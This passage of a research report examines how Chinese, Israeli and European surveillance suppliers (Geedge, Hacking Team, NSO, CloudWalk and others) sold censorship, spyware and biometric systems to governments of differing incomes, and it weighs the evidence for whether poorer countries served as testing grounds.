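Kazakhstan had already tried to read encrypted traffic. In December 2015 its main internet provider announced that users would have to install a "national security certificate". A phone with this certificate accepts the government's equipment as the website the user wanted, so the equipment can decrypt, read and re-encrypt the traffic. The plan stalled because the government had no practical way to put the certificate on every device. When officials tried again in 2019, Google, Mozilla and Apple resisted. Kazakhstan began working with Geedge at about that time, according to The Diplomat. A document from October 2020 lists network addresses for a national centre and 17 cities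 running Geedge products.

Geedge gave Kazakhstan a way to monitor and block traffic without having to persuade users to install anything. The public evidence that Geedge's equipment was installed is much stronger than the evidence that it was used against particular opponents. The internet outage during the protests of January 2022, for example, does not prove the equipment was used, because a government can order providers to switch off their networks without any inspection equipment.

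Geedge started work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war had broken out in the Tigray region. Global Voices reports that the authorities used the system to detect and respond to unrest. According to a support record in the leak, the customer lifted its blocks on YouTube and four other apps in July 2023, and traffic rose so sharply that it set off repeated alarms at one site. An earlier media report alleged that Safaricom, which runs one of Ethiopia's mobile networks, used deep packet inspection to help Ethiopian state agencies monitor communications. Safaricom (2025) called the allegations "entirely false, misleading, and unsupported by any credible evidence".

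Pakistan already had a national monitoring system when Geedge arrived. Sandvine, a Canadian company, installed the first version in 2018, according to Asia News Network's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems*. Sandvine left in 2023, and Geedge replaced its system with a more advanced one. Global Voices attributes Sandvine's departure to pressure from US sanctions, but the United States did not list the company until February 2024, so the listing itself cannot have been the cause.

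Sandvine withdrew its support but left its equipment behind, and an early version of the new system ran on it, according to Amnesty International's *Shadows of control*. Geedge offers to reuse existing hardware where it can. It installed its own equipment where undersea cables come ashore and at international exchanges, with help from a local contractor, A Hamson. In the other three countries, Geedge gave the governments capabilities they had not had before, according to The Globe and Mail.

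*Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) found that 19,406 of the million most popular internet domains were blocked in Pakistan, compared with 1,713 in Myanmar and 86 in Algeria. The researchers tested each domain from inside the country by starting an encrypted connection and checking whether something cut it off as soon as the site's name had crossed the network. They repeated each test 25 times to catch intermittent blocking. The tests do not show whose equipment did the blocking.

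Geedge started working in Myanmar in 2023, two years after the army overthrew the elected government. It helped the junta block 55 apps, including Signal, WhatsApp and several VPNs, according to Global Voices. The campaign group Justice For Myanmar named 13 telecommunications companies that hosted Geedge's equipment in their data centres. One of them, Frontiir, which had received investment from Denmark, Norway and Britain, denied helping with censorship or surveillance.

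The gravest allegation about Myanmar comes from a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which says that the junta used Geedge's tracking to find, arrest, torture and kill activists and journalists. The passages of Justice For Myanmar's own report that appear in the centre's *Silk Road of Surveillance* say only that the equipment can locate mobile phone users in real time and gives the junta an "enhanced capability" to hunt down its opponents. Tong and Cai found no direct evidence by December 2025 that the junta had used the system to hunt individuals. The allegation is plausible but, unlike the blocking in Myanmar, it is not well documented.

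### Where the features came from

The order of Geedge's deployments suggests that foreign contracts came first and Chinese provinces bought the product later. Tong and Cai, however, think that Geedge's foreign customers "inherit" features that China has already tested on its own population.

| Place | Income class at the time | Earliest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kazakhstan | Upper-middle | 2018 or 2019 |
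| Ethiopia | Low | About 2021 |
| Quanzhou, Fujian province, China | Upper-middle | Documented October 2021 |
| Xinjiang, China | Upper-middle | 2022 |
| Pakistan | Lower-middle | 2023 |
| Myanmar | Lower-middle | 2023 |

Some of these dates are approximate. Geedge's training slides for new employees date the start of a "South Asia" project to 2021 and a winning "East Africa" bid to May 2022, without naming the countries. If the countries are Pakistan and Ethiopia, the Pakistani project began about two years before the date in the table, and work in Ethiopia began before the formal contract. Starting work in Ethiopia before the contract would fit a pilot, which companies often run to convince a buyer that a finished product works.

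The gateway's inspection software is older than any of these projects. One of the gateway's core components is a platform called SAPP, according to a passage of the source-code study that Cimpanu quotes. MESA began deploying SAPP on a large scale in 2014, four years before Geedge existed, according to a timeline that Wu reproduces. MESA was a state laboratory working on Chinese government projects, so SAPP almost certainly first ran on Chinese traffic, and Tong and Cai appear to be right on this point.

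Geedge had equipment in Kazakhstan before the first dated evidence of its systems in Chinese provinces. Those provincial systems are separate from the national firewall, according to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*. It is therefore quite possible that Geedge learned in Kazakhstan how to run a complete filtering system for a government and then sold that experience to officials in Xinjiang, but proving it would require evidence of a feature or piece of code that moved from Kazakhstan to Xinjiang.

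Xinjiang has the clearest link to specific features. From 2022, Geedge and MESA worked there on a version of Cyber Narrator that could map a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and browsing. It could also alert officials when a chosen person entered a certain area, changed SIM cards, called abroad or used a VPN. Another feature used the locations of a monitored group to look for unusual gatherings. Global Voices calls Xinjiang a testing ground for these tools. However, Geedge's training slides date Cyber Narrator's launch to November 2020, so the program predates the Xinjiang project.

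The Xinjiang system adds internet records to the data that the region's police platforms already combined. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) used the leaked data to reconstruct how Uyghurs had used VPNs to evade censorship, which suggests how much such records contain. Efforts to block those VPNs remained unfinished. In July 2024, technologists and researchers met in Urumqi, the regional capital, to discuss how to stop people from getting round the firewall, according to The Globe and Mail.

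Projects elsewhere in China had more ordinary stated purposes. The Quanzhou document describes rules on a mobile network that blocked gambling sites and fraudulent apps and intercepted downloads of Android apps. In Jiangsu, Geedge worked on detecting scams. The same equipment can also block banned messaging apps, so a project against fraud can improve a censorship tool.

Tong and Cai point out that Geedge can send new features to foreign customers through software updates, but they give no example of a Xinjiang feature being sent this way. If the relationship maps reached Myanmar, people there would be subject to a tool that the Chinese authorities first tried on Uyghurs.

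This evidence does not show that a lower-income country was the first testing ground. China and Kazakhstan were both upper-middle-income countries when the relevant work began. Among the lower-income customers, Ethiopia could have preceded the Chinese provinces, and so could Pakistan if it was the "South Asia" customer of 2021. But nobody has identified a feature that Geedge tried first in either country. The company's ambitions also extend beyond poor countries. Its job advertisements offered postings of three to six months in Malaysia, which is upper-middle-income, and Bahrain, which is rich, as well as in Pakistan, Algeria and India.

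But Geedge's customers were buying an unfinished product. The source-code study describes a patchwork of borrowed code and temporary fixes. In one case, an update to the database that recognises apps made the core inspection program restart. When a supplier keeps rewriting software that already runs on a national network, every customer does some of the testing, in China as well as in Ethiopia.

### Ethiopian traffic in the laboratory's code

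The leak contains the most specific evidence so far that data from a poorer country reached a supplier's researchers. Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million working domain names from the files and tested whether they were blocked in China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria. They found 298,955 blocked sites that were on neither of the two standard lists used to study censorship.

Sheffey and colleagues traced the blocked domains back to the files that contained them. The largest number came from a file labelled "E21" in MESA's code collection, and InterSecLab identifies E21 as Ethiopia. The file's name suggests that it ranks the two million site names that appeared most often in encrypted connections, and 57,362 of those names were blocked in at least one of the places tested. A similar file has 20 October 2022 in its name. The researchers think both files came from taps on a live network,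 because neither matches any public list of popular sites. The collection also contains a file of the same kind that seems to come from Xinjiang, with 13,604 blocked names.

If the files are what they appear to be, someone recorded which sites people in Ethiopia were visiting and gave the results to a Chinese state laboratory. This fits InterSecLab's finding, reported by Global Voices, that Geedge shared data about its customers' internet users with students at MESA. The site names do not identify the people who visited them. The blocked names do not show what Ethiopia censors, because Sheffey and colleagues could not run tests there.

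This is good evidence that data left the customer, which is the first condition of supplier learning. There is also some evidence that engineers used it. The large files were in a folder of datasets for one of the gateway's programs, and another Ethiopian file was in a folder for testing blocking rules. But there is no evidence that the data changed what other customers received. The engineers may have used the Ethiopian names only to fix Ethiopia's own system, or a student may have needed them for a thesis. The leaked code may be complete enough to test this by checking whether names that occur only in the Ethiopian files later appeared in software that Geedge sent to Pakistan or Myanmar.

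A shared list of VPN servers comes closer to meeting all three conditions. According to Tong and Cai, Geedge compiles the addresses of VPNs and similar tools from all its deployments into one database. When the system detects a server in one country, customers elsewhere can block it almost immediately. A person in Myanmar who uses a new VPN could unknowingly help the authorities in Kazakhstan or Xinjiang block it. Tong and Cai describe how the database works but do not trace a particular server from one country to another.

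This kind of learning differs from what campaigners usually have in mind. A list of server addresses does not make an algorithm more accurate the way more faces might improve facial recognition. Customers also benefit from each other's discoveries, so a poor country gains from those made in China as well as the reverse. InterSecLab's argument that Chinese suppliers learn from their foreign deployments is fairly well supported, but there is no sign that Geedge chose poor countries for that purpose.

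### How much of this is AI?

Most of the blocking needs no machine learning, because the gateway checks a site's name or a server's address against a list. Even the alerts in Xinjiang could run on simple rules, since a phone company already knows when somebody changes a SIM card or calls abroad.

Machine learning mainly helps identify encrypted traffic that isn't already on a block list. WIRED's report on the leak described software that estimates whether an encrypted connection belongs to a VPN based on the connection's outward features. Sheffey and colleagues found thousands of blocked domains in a part of MESA's code called "intelligence-learning-engine", in a folder of tools for finding VPN servers. Once such software finds a server, the system can add the server's address to an ordinary block list.

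Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument about false alarms is weaker for blocking. If a classifier wrongly flags 10,000 connections as VPNs, the system can drop them all without anyone reviewing them. Some banks and foreign companies will complain, and officials can exempt them. False alarms become a problem again when police use the same flags to decide whom to question, because many people use VPNs for work or to watch films.

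## Spyware and phone-extraction tools

Network inspection equipment cannot read encrypted messages, so a government that wants the text has to get it from the sender's or recipient's phone, where it appears unencrypted. Companies sell spyware, which does this remotely, and phone-extraction tools, which work only on a phone that officers have in hand.

### How the tools work and how researchers find them

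Spyware can copy a phone's contents, track its owner, and let its operator listen to calls and switch on the microphone. Some products infect a phone only if the owner opens a link or a file. The most expensive need no action from the owner. The operator can be in another country, so governments often use spyware against exiles.

An extraction tool connects to a phone and copies its contents, sometimes including deleted files, and often works on locked phones. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that more than 2,000 US law enforcement agencies have bought such tools. Some use them in cases as minor as shoplifting and graffiti. In Botswana, police used them to look for a journalist's sources.

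The buyer's police or intelligence officers normally operate these tools, and the supplier provides training, updates and technical support. This lets governments use spyware they could not have written themselves. The United States, Israel, China and Russia also have their own hacking units, so a count of commercial buyers leaves out much of what the most capable states do.

Researchers usually start with a suspicious message or device. In 2012 Bloomberg News gave Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, malicious software that Bahraini dissidents had received. Citizen Lab's *From Bahrain With Love* (2012) identified the software as part of FinFisher, a product of the Anglo-German company Gamma.

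Infected devices send the data they collect to a server. Researchers can study how that server responds to a connection and then search the internet for others that respond the same way. Citizen Lab's *You Only Click Twice* (2013) reports a two-month search of this kind that found 36 FinFisher servers in 19 countries. Including the results of earlier searches, the total was 25 countries, among them Germany, Japan and the United States.

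A server's location does not prove that the local government is a customer, since anyone can rent server space abroad. The evidence on Ethiopia was stronger because the spyware there used photographs of members of Ginbot 7, a banned opposition group, as bait and communicated with a server on the state telephone company's network.

### Seventy-four buyers

Feldstein and Kot's inventory lists 74 governments that bought spyware or extraction tools between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. The world had about as many democracies as autocracies at the time, so autocracies were roughly one and a half times as likely to appear on the list. Fifty-six of the governments bought from companies with ties to Israel.

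The inventory names buyers but does not sort them by income, so the table matches them to the World Bank's income classes for the year to June 2026. It counts Ethiopia, which was unclassified that year, as low-income and leaves out Venezuela, which has been unclassified since 2020.

| Income class | Buyers | Autocracies | Democracies | Buyers as a share of the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
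| Low | 6 | 6 | 0 | 23% |
| Lower-middle | 19 | 18 | 1 | 38% |
| Upper-middle | 22 | 11 | 11 | 41% |
| High | 26 | 8 | 18 | 30% |

Only about a third of the buyers were lower-income countries. The share of high-income countries that were buyers is too low, because the World Bank's list includes more than 20 territories, such as Guam and Aruba, that are unlikely to buy spyware of their own. Without them, the share would be close to 40 percent. Some countries have also moved to a different income group since they bought.

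The difference in regime type is much larger. Of the 25 lower-income buyers, all but Ghana were autocracies, while most of the high-income buyers were democracies. Poor democracies such as Senegal, Malawi and Nepal do not appear among the buyers, so poverty alone does not seem to make a government buy these tools.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in April 2026 that 100 countries had commercial spyware, according to SC Media's *UK intelligence warns of widespread commercial spyware access by governments*. In 2023, SC Media reported the centre's figure as just over 80. Neither figure comes with a list of countries, so nobody can sort the countries by income.

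### Who bought first, and who abused it first

The Italian company Hacking Team made its first recorded government sale in 2004, to Italy's police. Spain's intelligence service bought its software in 2006, and agencies in Singapore and Hungary did so in 2008. Morocco became the first lower-income customer in 2009, and Ethiopia followed in 2012. Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* confirms the date for Morocco. Countries that were lower-income when they bought eventually supplied about a quarter of the company's government revenue, which Vice put at €40 million.

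Bahrain, a high-income monarchy, was an early FinFisher customer, though the first is unknown. The Intercept's *Leaked Files* (2014) describes records of spyware on 77 computers between 2010 and 2012. On 24 January 2011, Mohamed Altajer, a human rights lawyer, received a disc containing a secretly filmed video of him and his wife, along with a demand that he stop defending activists. According to the records, spyware reached his computer the same day. Another target, the opposition leader Hassan Mushaima, is serving a life sentence.

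The Bahraini operators complained to FinFisher that they were "losing targets daily" because of faults in the software. Campaigners describe much the same pattern, in which a supplier hears about an unreliable product from a customer using it during a crackdown, but Bahrain was a rich country. A Bahraini government spokesman said that, to his knowledge, the government did not use FinFisher.

Mexico is the best candidate for a foreign testing ground. The Israeli company NSO Group was a year old and had no customers outside Israel when it sold its Pegasus spyware to Mexico in 2011, according to The Daily Beast's *Scandal, Spyware, and 69 Pounds of Weed*. Kitroeff and Bergman (2023), in *How Mexico Became the Biggest User*, trace the start of Pegasus to a demonstration in a Mexican cabaret that March. In September about 30 NSO employees flew in to install the software, test it and train about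 30 soldiers and officers, according to a passage quoted in Mexico Solidarity's *Between Spies & Corruption*. The testing may have been only a check that the installation worked. Mexico was also an upper-middle-income country and could pay well. Its federal agencies spent some $80 million on NSO's products over the next few years, Security Affairs reported.

The next table lists the earliest well-documented political targets in each place. Intellexa, a group of companies founded by a former Israeli intelligence officer, sells the Predator spyware.

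| Place | Income class at the time | Supplier | Political targets | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bahrain | High | FinFisher | Lawyer, opposition leader | 2011 |
| Morocco | Lower-middle | Hacking Team | Independent news site | 2012 |
| United Arab Emirates | High | Hacking Team | Human rights activist | 2012 |
| Ethiopia | Low | FinFisher, Hacking Team | Opposition supporters, exiled journalists | By 2013 |
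| Mexico | Upper-middle | NSO Group | Journalists | 2015 |
| Spain | High | NSO Group, Candiru | Catalan politicians and activists | 2017 |
| Hungary | High | NSO Group | Journalists | By 2019 |
| Poland | High | NSO Group | Opposition politicians | 2019 |
| Egypt | Lower-middle | Intellexa | Exiled politician | 2021 |
| Greece | High | Intellexa | Journalist, opposition leader | 2021 |

Commercial spyware was first tried in rich or upper-middle-income countries, and its first well-documented political use was in Bahrain, a wealthy autocracy. Morocco and Ethiopia followed only a year or two later, a much shorter delay than one would expect from their incomes.

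Spyware that governments write for themselves makes it less clear which countries adopted these tools first. In 2009 researchers, including some from Citizen Lab, found spyware in the Dalai Lama's offices that connected to servers in China, then a lower-middle-income country. They could not prove that the Chinese state had put it there.

### Abuse in rich democracies

Most of the known abuse in European democracies came later. Spain's national government probably targeted more than 65 Catalan politicians, officials and activists between 2017 and 2020, using Pegasus or spyware from Candiru, another Israeli company. In Poland, operators used Pegasus against opposition figures, and the leader of the governing Law and Justice party admitted that the state had bought it. Hungary is a member of the European Union, but Feldstein and Kot class it as an autocracy that holds elections. Pegasus operators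 there monitored journalists, lawyers, opposition politicians and media owners.

Greece's intelligence service used Predator spyware against the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis and the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, according to Feldstein and Kot. Greece was also a base for exporting Predator. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* recounts that a European Parliament inquiry found the Greek government had helped the spyware reach Sudan, where the Rapid Support Forces militia abused it. In this case, a low-income country got spyware that was already in use in a richer one.

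The most prominent recent case is in Italy. In 2025 WhatsApp said Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon, had been used to target dozens of its users, including journalists and activists. An Italian parliamentary committee later confirmed that the country's intelligence services had used Graphite against activists who rescue migrants at sea, and said this was lawful. It found no evidence that they had used it against Francesco Cancellato, an Italian editor who had received a warning from WhatsApp.

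The scandal does not seem to have hurt Paragon's business. Paragon and its sister company REDLattice had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29 percent, and plan to go public, according to ThreatCluster's *Global Surge in Government Access to Commercial Spyware Threatens Privacy*.

### Where investigators looked

This sequence may partly reflect where people looked. Korzak (2026) notes in *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware* that the first widespread reports of abuse followed the Arab uprisings. Journalists were watching Arab governments closely then, and few people were checking phones for spyware in Warsaw or Madrid.

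Victims enter the record only if they suspect something and reach someone who can examine their device. Exiles and journalists with foreign contacts are more likely to do this than a union organiser in a provincial town. Many of the known Ethiopian targets lived in the United States or Britain. Amnesty International's investigators have also found that iPhones keep many more traces of past infections than ordinary Android phones, which are far more common in poor countries. The record therefore misses victims in lower-income countries, though it also misses customers in rich countries for other reasons.

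The Hacking Team leak provided a rare check on Citizen Lab's list of governments suspected of using the company's spyware, and showed that the list was accurate but incomplete. Citizen Lab had named 21 governments in February 2014, most of which it identified by tracing servers. A hacker published the company's files the next year, and the customer list that IFEX carried names 36 countries. These include 20 of the 21 that Citizen Lab named, and the other, Turkey, appears elsewhere in the leaked records.

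By recent income classes, Citizen Lab had found six of the eight lower-income customers on the leaked list but only eight of the 20 high-income ones. Four of the customers it missed first bought the software in 2014, probably too late for Citizen Lab to find them. Excluding those four, it had found all six lower-income customers and eight of the 18 high-income ones. The public record therefore made Hacking Team's customers look poorer than they were.

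Another check comes from a list WhatsApp filed in its lawsuit against NSO, showing where 1,223 people were when Pegasus operators targeted them through its app in 2019. WhatsApp detected the attack itself, so the list does not depend on who sought help. Mexico had the most targets, with 456, followed by India with 100 and Bahrain with 82. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports between 51 and 69 each for Morocco, Pakistan, Indonesia and Israel. France had seven, Britain and Canada two each, and the United States one, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Second in Pegasus Spyware Targets, Reveals Meta Court Filing*.

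If investigators had overlooked targets in rich democracies, WhatsApp should have found many more there, but it didn't. Its list also doesn't show that the poorest countries had the most targets. Bahrain had about one target for every 20,000 people, Mexico one for every 280,000 and India one for every 14 million.

The list covers only one product, Pegasus, over about two months. Fewer people use WhatsApp in the United States than in India, and NSO has long said that Pegasus cannot target American numbers. A target's location also does not show which government was responsible. Syria had 11 targets, for example, but CTech cautions that a country on the list was not necessarily a customer. WhatsApp identified only a little over 100 targets as activists, journalists or other members of civil society, so some of the others may have been genuine criminal suspects.

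The two checks suggest that researchers missed many customers in rich countries but were broadly right that Pegasus targets were concentrated outside the richest democracies. Those democracies may have used spyware more sparingly, or relied on tools they built themselves, which a leak from a commercial vendor would not reveal.

### How much of this is AI?

Spyware relies on flaws in a phone's software, and extraction tools mainly copy files, so neither needs much AI. AI is mainly useful for sorting the data they collect, and extraction companies such as Cellebrite now sell software for that.

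AI may also make break-ins easier. The National Cyber Security Centre expects that attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old systems on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That forecast is about infrastructure, but if the same happens with phones, people with old handsets will be the most exposed, and many of them live in poor countries.

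Spyware is still a useful precedent for AI because it shows how quickly software can reach a poor state without skilled programmers of its own. Ethiopia had Hacking Team's product eight years after the Italian police did. Uganda paid the company about €920,000, less than 1 percent of what its Huawei camera system cost. For the spyware, neither country had to put up poles, lay cables or wait for a development loan.

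The trade also survived the failure of its best-known suppliers. A leak crippled Hacking Team in 2015 and FinFisher became insolvent in 2022, but by then governments had switched to NSO and Intellexa. The United States has since put both on its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations, and another supplier, Paragon, is growing. Some attackers do not need a supplier. Feldstein and Kot describe a hacking group based in Pakistan that targeted officials and activists with a barely altered free program from the code-sharing site GitHub.

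## Trials on people in poorer places and what suppliers learned

Suppliers of biometric systems have more to gain from trying their products on new people than spyware suppliers do, because how well a biometric system works depends on the bodies it measures, while spyware works much the same on anyone's phone. The closest example to an actual trial began in 2002, when the UN refugee agency started scanning the irises of Afghans going home from Pakistan. Both countries were low-income at the time.

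### Iris scans for returning Afghans

After a US-led coalition drove the Taliban from power, foreign donors paid for cash grants to encourage refugees to return. The agency worried that some people would claim more than once, and an American technology company offered iris recognition to prevent this. *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age* (Jacobsen and Steinacker, 2021) reports that staff scanned the irises of every returning refugee over the age of 12, and later those of children from about age 6. Software compared each scan with all the earlier ones, and anyone whose iris was already in the database got no grant. By 2021 the database held well over four million images.

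Iris recognition was already in use elsewhere. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had opened an iris-scanning lane for paying frequent flyers in 2001, and the United Arab Emirates began using the technology at its borders at about the same time. The scale in Pakistan was new. Jacobsen and Steinacker write that nobody then had an automated registration system that could handle several million people.

Scale affects accuracy because each search consists of many comparisons, and every comparison carries a small risk of a false match. If that risk is *p* and the database holds *N* irises, the chance that an honest newcomer wrongly matches somebody is:

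1 − (1 − p)^N

If the chance of a false match between two irises is one in a billion, the chance of a false match when searching a database is about 1 in 10,000 with 100,000 irises and 1 in 250 with four million. Madianou, citing Jacobsen, notes that none of the agency's reports mentioned the risk of false matches.

A refugee whom the software wrongly matched could not appeal. The agency had stored every iris image without a name to protect privacy, so nobody could show that the matching iris belonged to someone else. Staff could not overrule the software either. The agency's representative in the operation saw this as a strength, saying that "the machine can't make a mistake". Jacobsen and Steinacker report that it took 15 years for anyone to discover the problem.

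We don't know how many people lost their grants this way. Between March and October 2002 the agency turned away more than 396,000 of 1.8 million people. Madianou applies an error rate of 2 to 3 percent to those 396,000 and estimates up to 11,800 wrongful refusals. But the rate should apply to honest claimants, since they are the ones who can be falsely matched. If the other 1.4 million people were all honest and all had their irises scanned, the same rate would give roughly 28,000 to 42,000 errors. The true number could also be much lower, because staff may have caught many of the 396,000 without a scan.

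Jacobsen sees the programme as an experiment that helped correct the technology's performance before governments used it on their own citizens. In a 2015 book that Madianou cites, Jacobsen adds that companies working with aid agencies gain publicity, access to data and a chance to pilot new products.

In a post that complicates this argument, she and Steinacker write that the Afghan system "has never been replicated elsewhere". Both claims could be true, since iris recognition spread widely even though the anonymous database did not. The agency's current system links each image to a person, so that staff can check a doubtful match. But the best-documented lesson is one the agency learned about its own design, and it took 15 years. The post gives no sign that the American company improved its software because of the Afghan scans.

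The programme was not repression either. People lost money because a computer system wrongly identified them as fraudsters, not because of their politics.

### Refugee payments and military watchlists

By 2018 the refugee agency had biometric records of 7.1 million people in 60 countries. Many of its offices did not seem to need them. Only one of the five country operations that UN auditors examined in 2016 used biometrics to identify people during aid distributions.

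At a supermarket in Jordan's Zaatari refugee camp, Syrian customers buy food by looking into an iris scanner. The refugee agency's database confirms who they are, and the World Food Programme pays the shop. The programme records these payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries nobody can delete. Madianou reports that the scheme, called Building Blocks, served about 100,000 people in Jordanian camps and was due to expand to 500,000. Robert Opp, the programme's head of innovation, came close to describing it as a trial when he admitted that a simple spreadsheet could have done the job and called the scheme "the beginning for us".

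The ledger was the experimental part. IrisGuard, the company behind the scanners, had already supplied iris recognition for border control in the United Arab Emirates, so it brought experience from a rich country to a refugee camp. Jordan moved between the World Bank's lower-middle and upper-middle income classes in those years.

Refugees face a more serious danger if governments obtain their data. The UN auditors found that the agency had shared personal data with the Central African Republic, India and Thailand without assessing how well those governments would protect it. In 2017 and 2018, the agency and Bangladesh's government jointly registered 900,000 Rohingya who had fled persecution in Myanmar. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had then given Myanmar data on at least 830,000 refugees so that Myanmar could decide whom to take back. The agency said it had asked the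 refugees for permission.

The US military built a separate biometric system in Afghanistan. It collected data from Afghans who worked with coalition forces and from people soldiers met in the field, then checked both groups against a watchlist that included wanted terrorists. The records identified people by name. When the Taliban returned to power in August 2021, they reportedly captured some of the system's devices. Jacobsen and Steinacker feared that the Taliban would use them at checkpoints or hospitals to find people who had helped the Americans.

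That would be political repression with equipment a rich country had brought in for another purpose, but the post describes a risk and does not document a case. American forces were using similar equipment in Iraq, and it is unclear in which country soldiers first tried each feature.

### Why a supplier would want African faces

Jili and Madianou both cite a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru as evidence that facial recognition works badly on dark-skinned people. The study found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. But the software it tested guessed a person's gender from a photograph and did not try to identify anyone.

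Better evidence comes from NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, which in 2019 published tests of 189 facial recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. With good photographs, false positives, in which the software matches two different people, were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. The rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100. Failures to match two photographs of the same person varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

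Several Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This suggests that training data matters a lot, which supports Jili's explanation of CloudWalk's interest in Zimbabwe.

The size of the gap now depends on the product. As early as 2019, some of the most accurate algorithms showed almost no measurable difference in false positives when they searched a large database. But older software stays in use for years. In December 2025, The Guardian reported on tests of a program that British police use to search their national database. At one setting, false matches occurred in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

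A supplier can also reduce false positives without collecting new faces. In a country where nearly everyone is Black, police can require a higher similarity score before the software reports a match, though they will then miss more of the people they are looking for. RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe* quotes a CloudWalk employee on "recalibrating the system for darker skin metrics", which may refer to this kind of adjustment.

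CloudWalk also advertised a scanner that projects patterned light onto a face to measure its shape. Zheng explains in *Capturing the Face*, a January 2026 essay, that this method records depth and contours instead of colour, so skin tone should matter less. Ordinary identity photographs contain no depth measurements, so Zimbabwe's records may have been less useful for this product.

### What CloudWalk got from Zimbabwe

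Zimbabwe was still a low-income country when its officials attended the signing ceremony at CloudWalk's headquarters in Guangzhou on 26 March 2018. The agreement covered finance, security and aviation, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Academy of Science CloudWalk to Export AI Technology to Zimbabwe*. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* reported plans for facial recognition at airports, railway stations and bus stations, and for a national face database.

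Zimbabweans learned about the CloudWalk deal largely from the Chinese press. *Facial recognition technology and privacy rights* (2018), by the local media-freedom group MISA Zimbabwe, called the details of the country's new agreements with China "sketchy" and relied on the Chinese newspaper Global Times for this one. The deal's most controversial term allowed CloudWalk to train its algorithms on Zimbabweans' data, according to Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020).

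In May 2018, CloudWalk was still waiting for the Zimbabwean government's database and was training its software on faces it had collected itself, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. The article summarised a Global Times interview with Yao Zhiqiang, a research director at CloudWalk. Uncertainty before that year's election had affected the project, and the next stage required cameras and a better network.

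The government then seems to have pushed for a better deal. *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, Baker's case study for the non-profit The Engine Room, says that officials did so after realising the value of the data, which led Hikvision to make an offer. A consultant involved in the negotiations said, "We were just giving away our data". Baker's source is Prasso's 2019 Bloomberg article, *China's Digital Silk Road Is Looking More Like an Iron Curtain*. In December 2022, the Zimbabwe Independent's *Surveillance to consolidate political power* similarly reported that the agreement had stalled when the government asked for a discount after learning that the facial data would go to China.

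Many accounts nonetheless treat the transfer as fact. Biometric Update ran the headline *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* in June 2022, though the article says only that the company is "getting nearer" to a database of registered voters. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) describes CloudWalk as already harvesting voter registration data.

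*Algorithmic Coloniality*, a 2024 study by Travers, makes the fullest academic case, drawing on interviews and surveys with ten Zimbabwean experts. Travers considers the transfer confirmed, citing press reports and two informants, but neither informant points to a particular document or delivery. According to the study, Yao described training on data that Zimbabwe had supplied, but Biometric Update, summarizing what appears to be the same interview, reported that the company was still waiting for the data.

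Zheng found that the key source for the transfer is this Global Times interview, which survives only in a web archive because the newspaper deleted it. Zheng nonetheless writes that the agreement led to mass collection of Zimbabweans' data, citing Chinese articles from 2018. The US Treasury cited the data deal when it restricted investment in CloudWalk in 2021, but that does not prove the data was delivered. Zimbabwe probably agreed to hand over its citizens' facial data, but nobody has publicly shown that it did so or that CloudWalk's software improved as a result.

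Chinese companies had other ways to obtain images of African faces. Guangzhou has hosted hundreds of thousands of African migrants over the past two decades, and a company that sells popular phones may not need a deal with an interior ministry to collect images. Transsion, a phone maker from southern China, had more than 30 percent of Africa's smartphone market when it launched a camera tuned for darker skin in 2018. It reportedly analysed several million photographs of dark-skinned Africans, though Zheng could not establish how it collected them. More recently, it worked with the University of Leeds to measure how different skin tones reflect light, an approach Zheng considers more attentive to consent.

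Zimbabwe has facial recognition cameras, but CloudWalk's role is hard to separate from that of other suppliers. Christopher Mutsvangwa, a former presidential adviser, confirmed in 2018 that CloudWalk equipment had arrived, according to Travers. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe to use Hikvision facial recognition technology for border control* reported that Hikvision had agreed to supply software for the country's entry points. Hikvision and Huawei have also provided cameras in Harare and Bulawayo. Reports conflict on how much of this technology works. Travers cites research from 2020 that found court records contained no conviction based on the cameras.

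Zimbabwe is still installing surveillance cameras. CITE's *Zim’s AI surveillance cameras spark constitutional concerns* describes cameras with face and number-plate recognition in street lights and parking zones in four cities. Msonza (2025), in *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025*, calls Zimbabwe a site of experimentation but says its use of AI is still "nascent".

Travers's informants believe that the government uses surveillance against opposition politicians and activists. The study's main example is from May 2020, when three opposition activists, Joana Mamombe, Cecilia Chimbiri and Netsai Marova, disappeared from police custody after a protest and were reportedly tortured and sexually assaulted. President Emmerson Mnangagwa denied that they had been abducted, claiming that the state could trace where they had walked and slept and whom they had spoken to.

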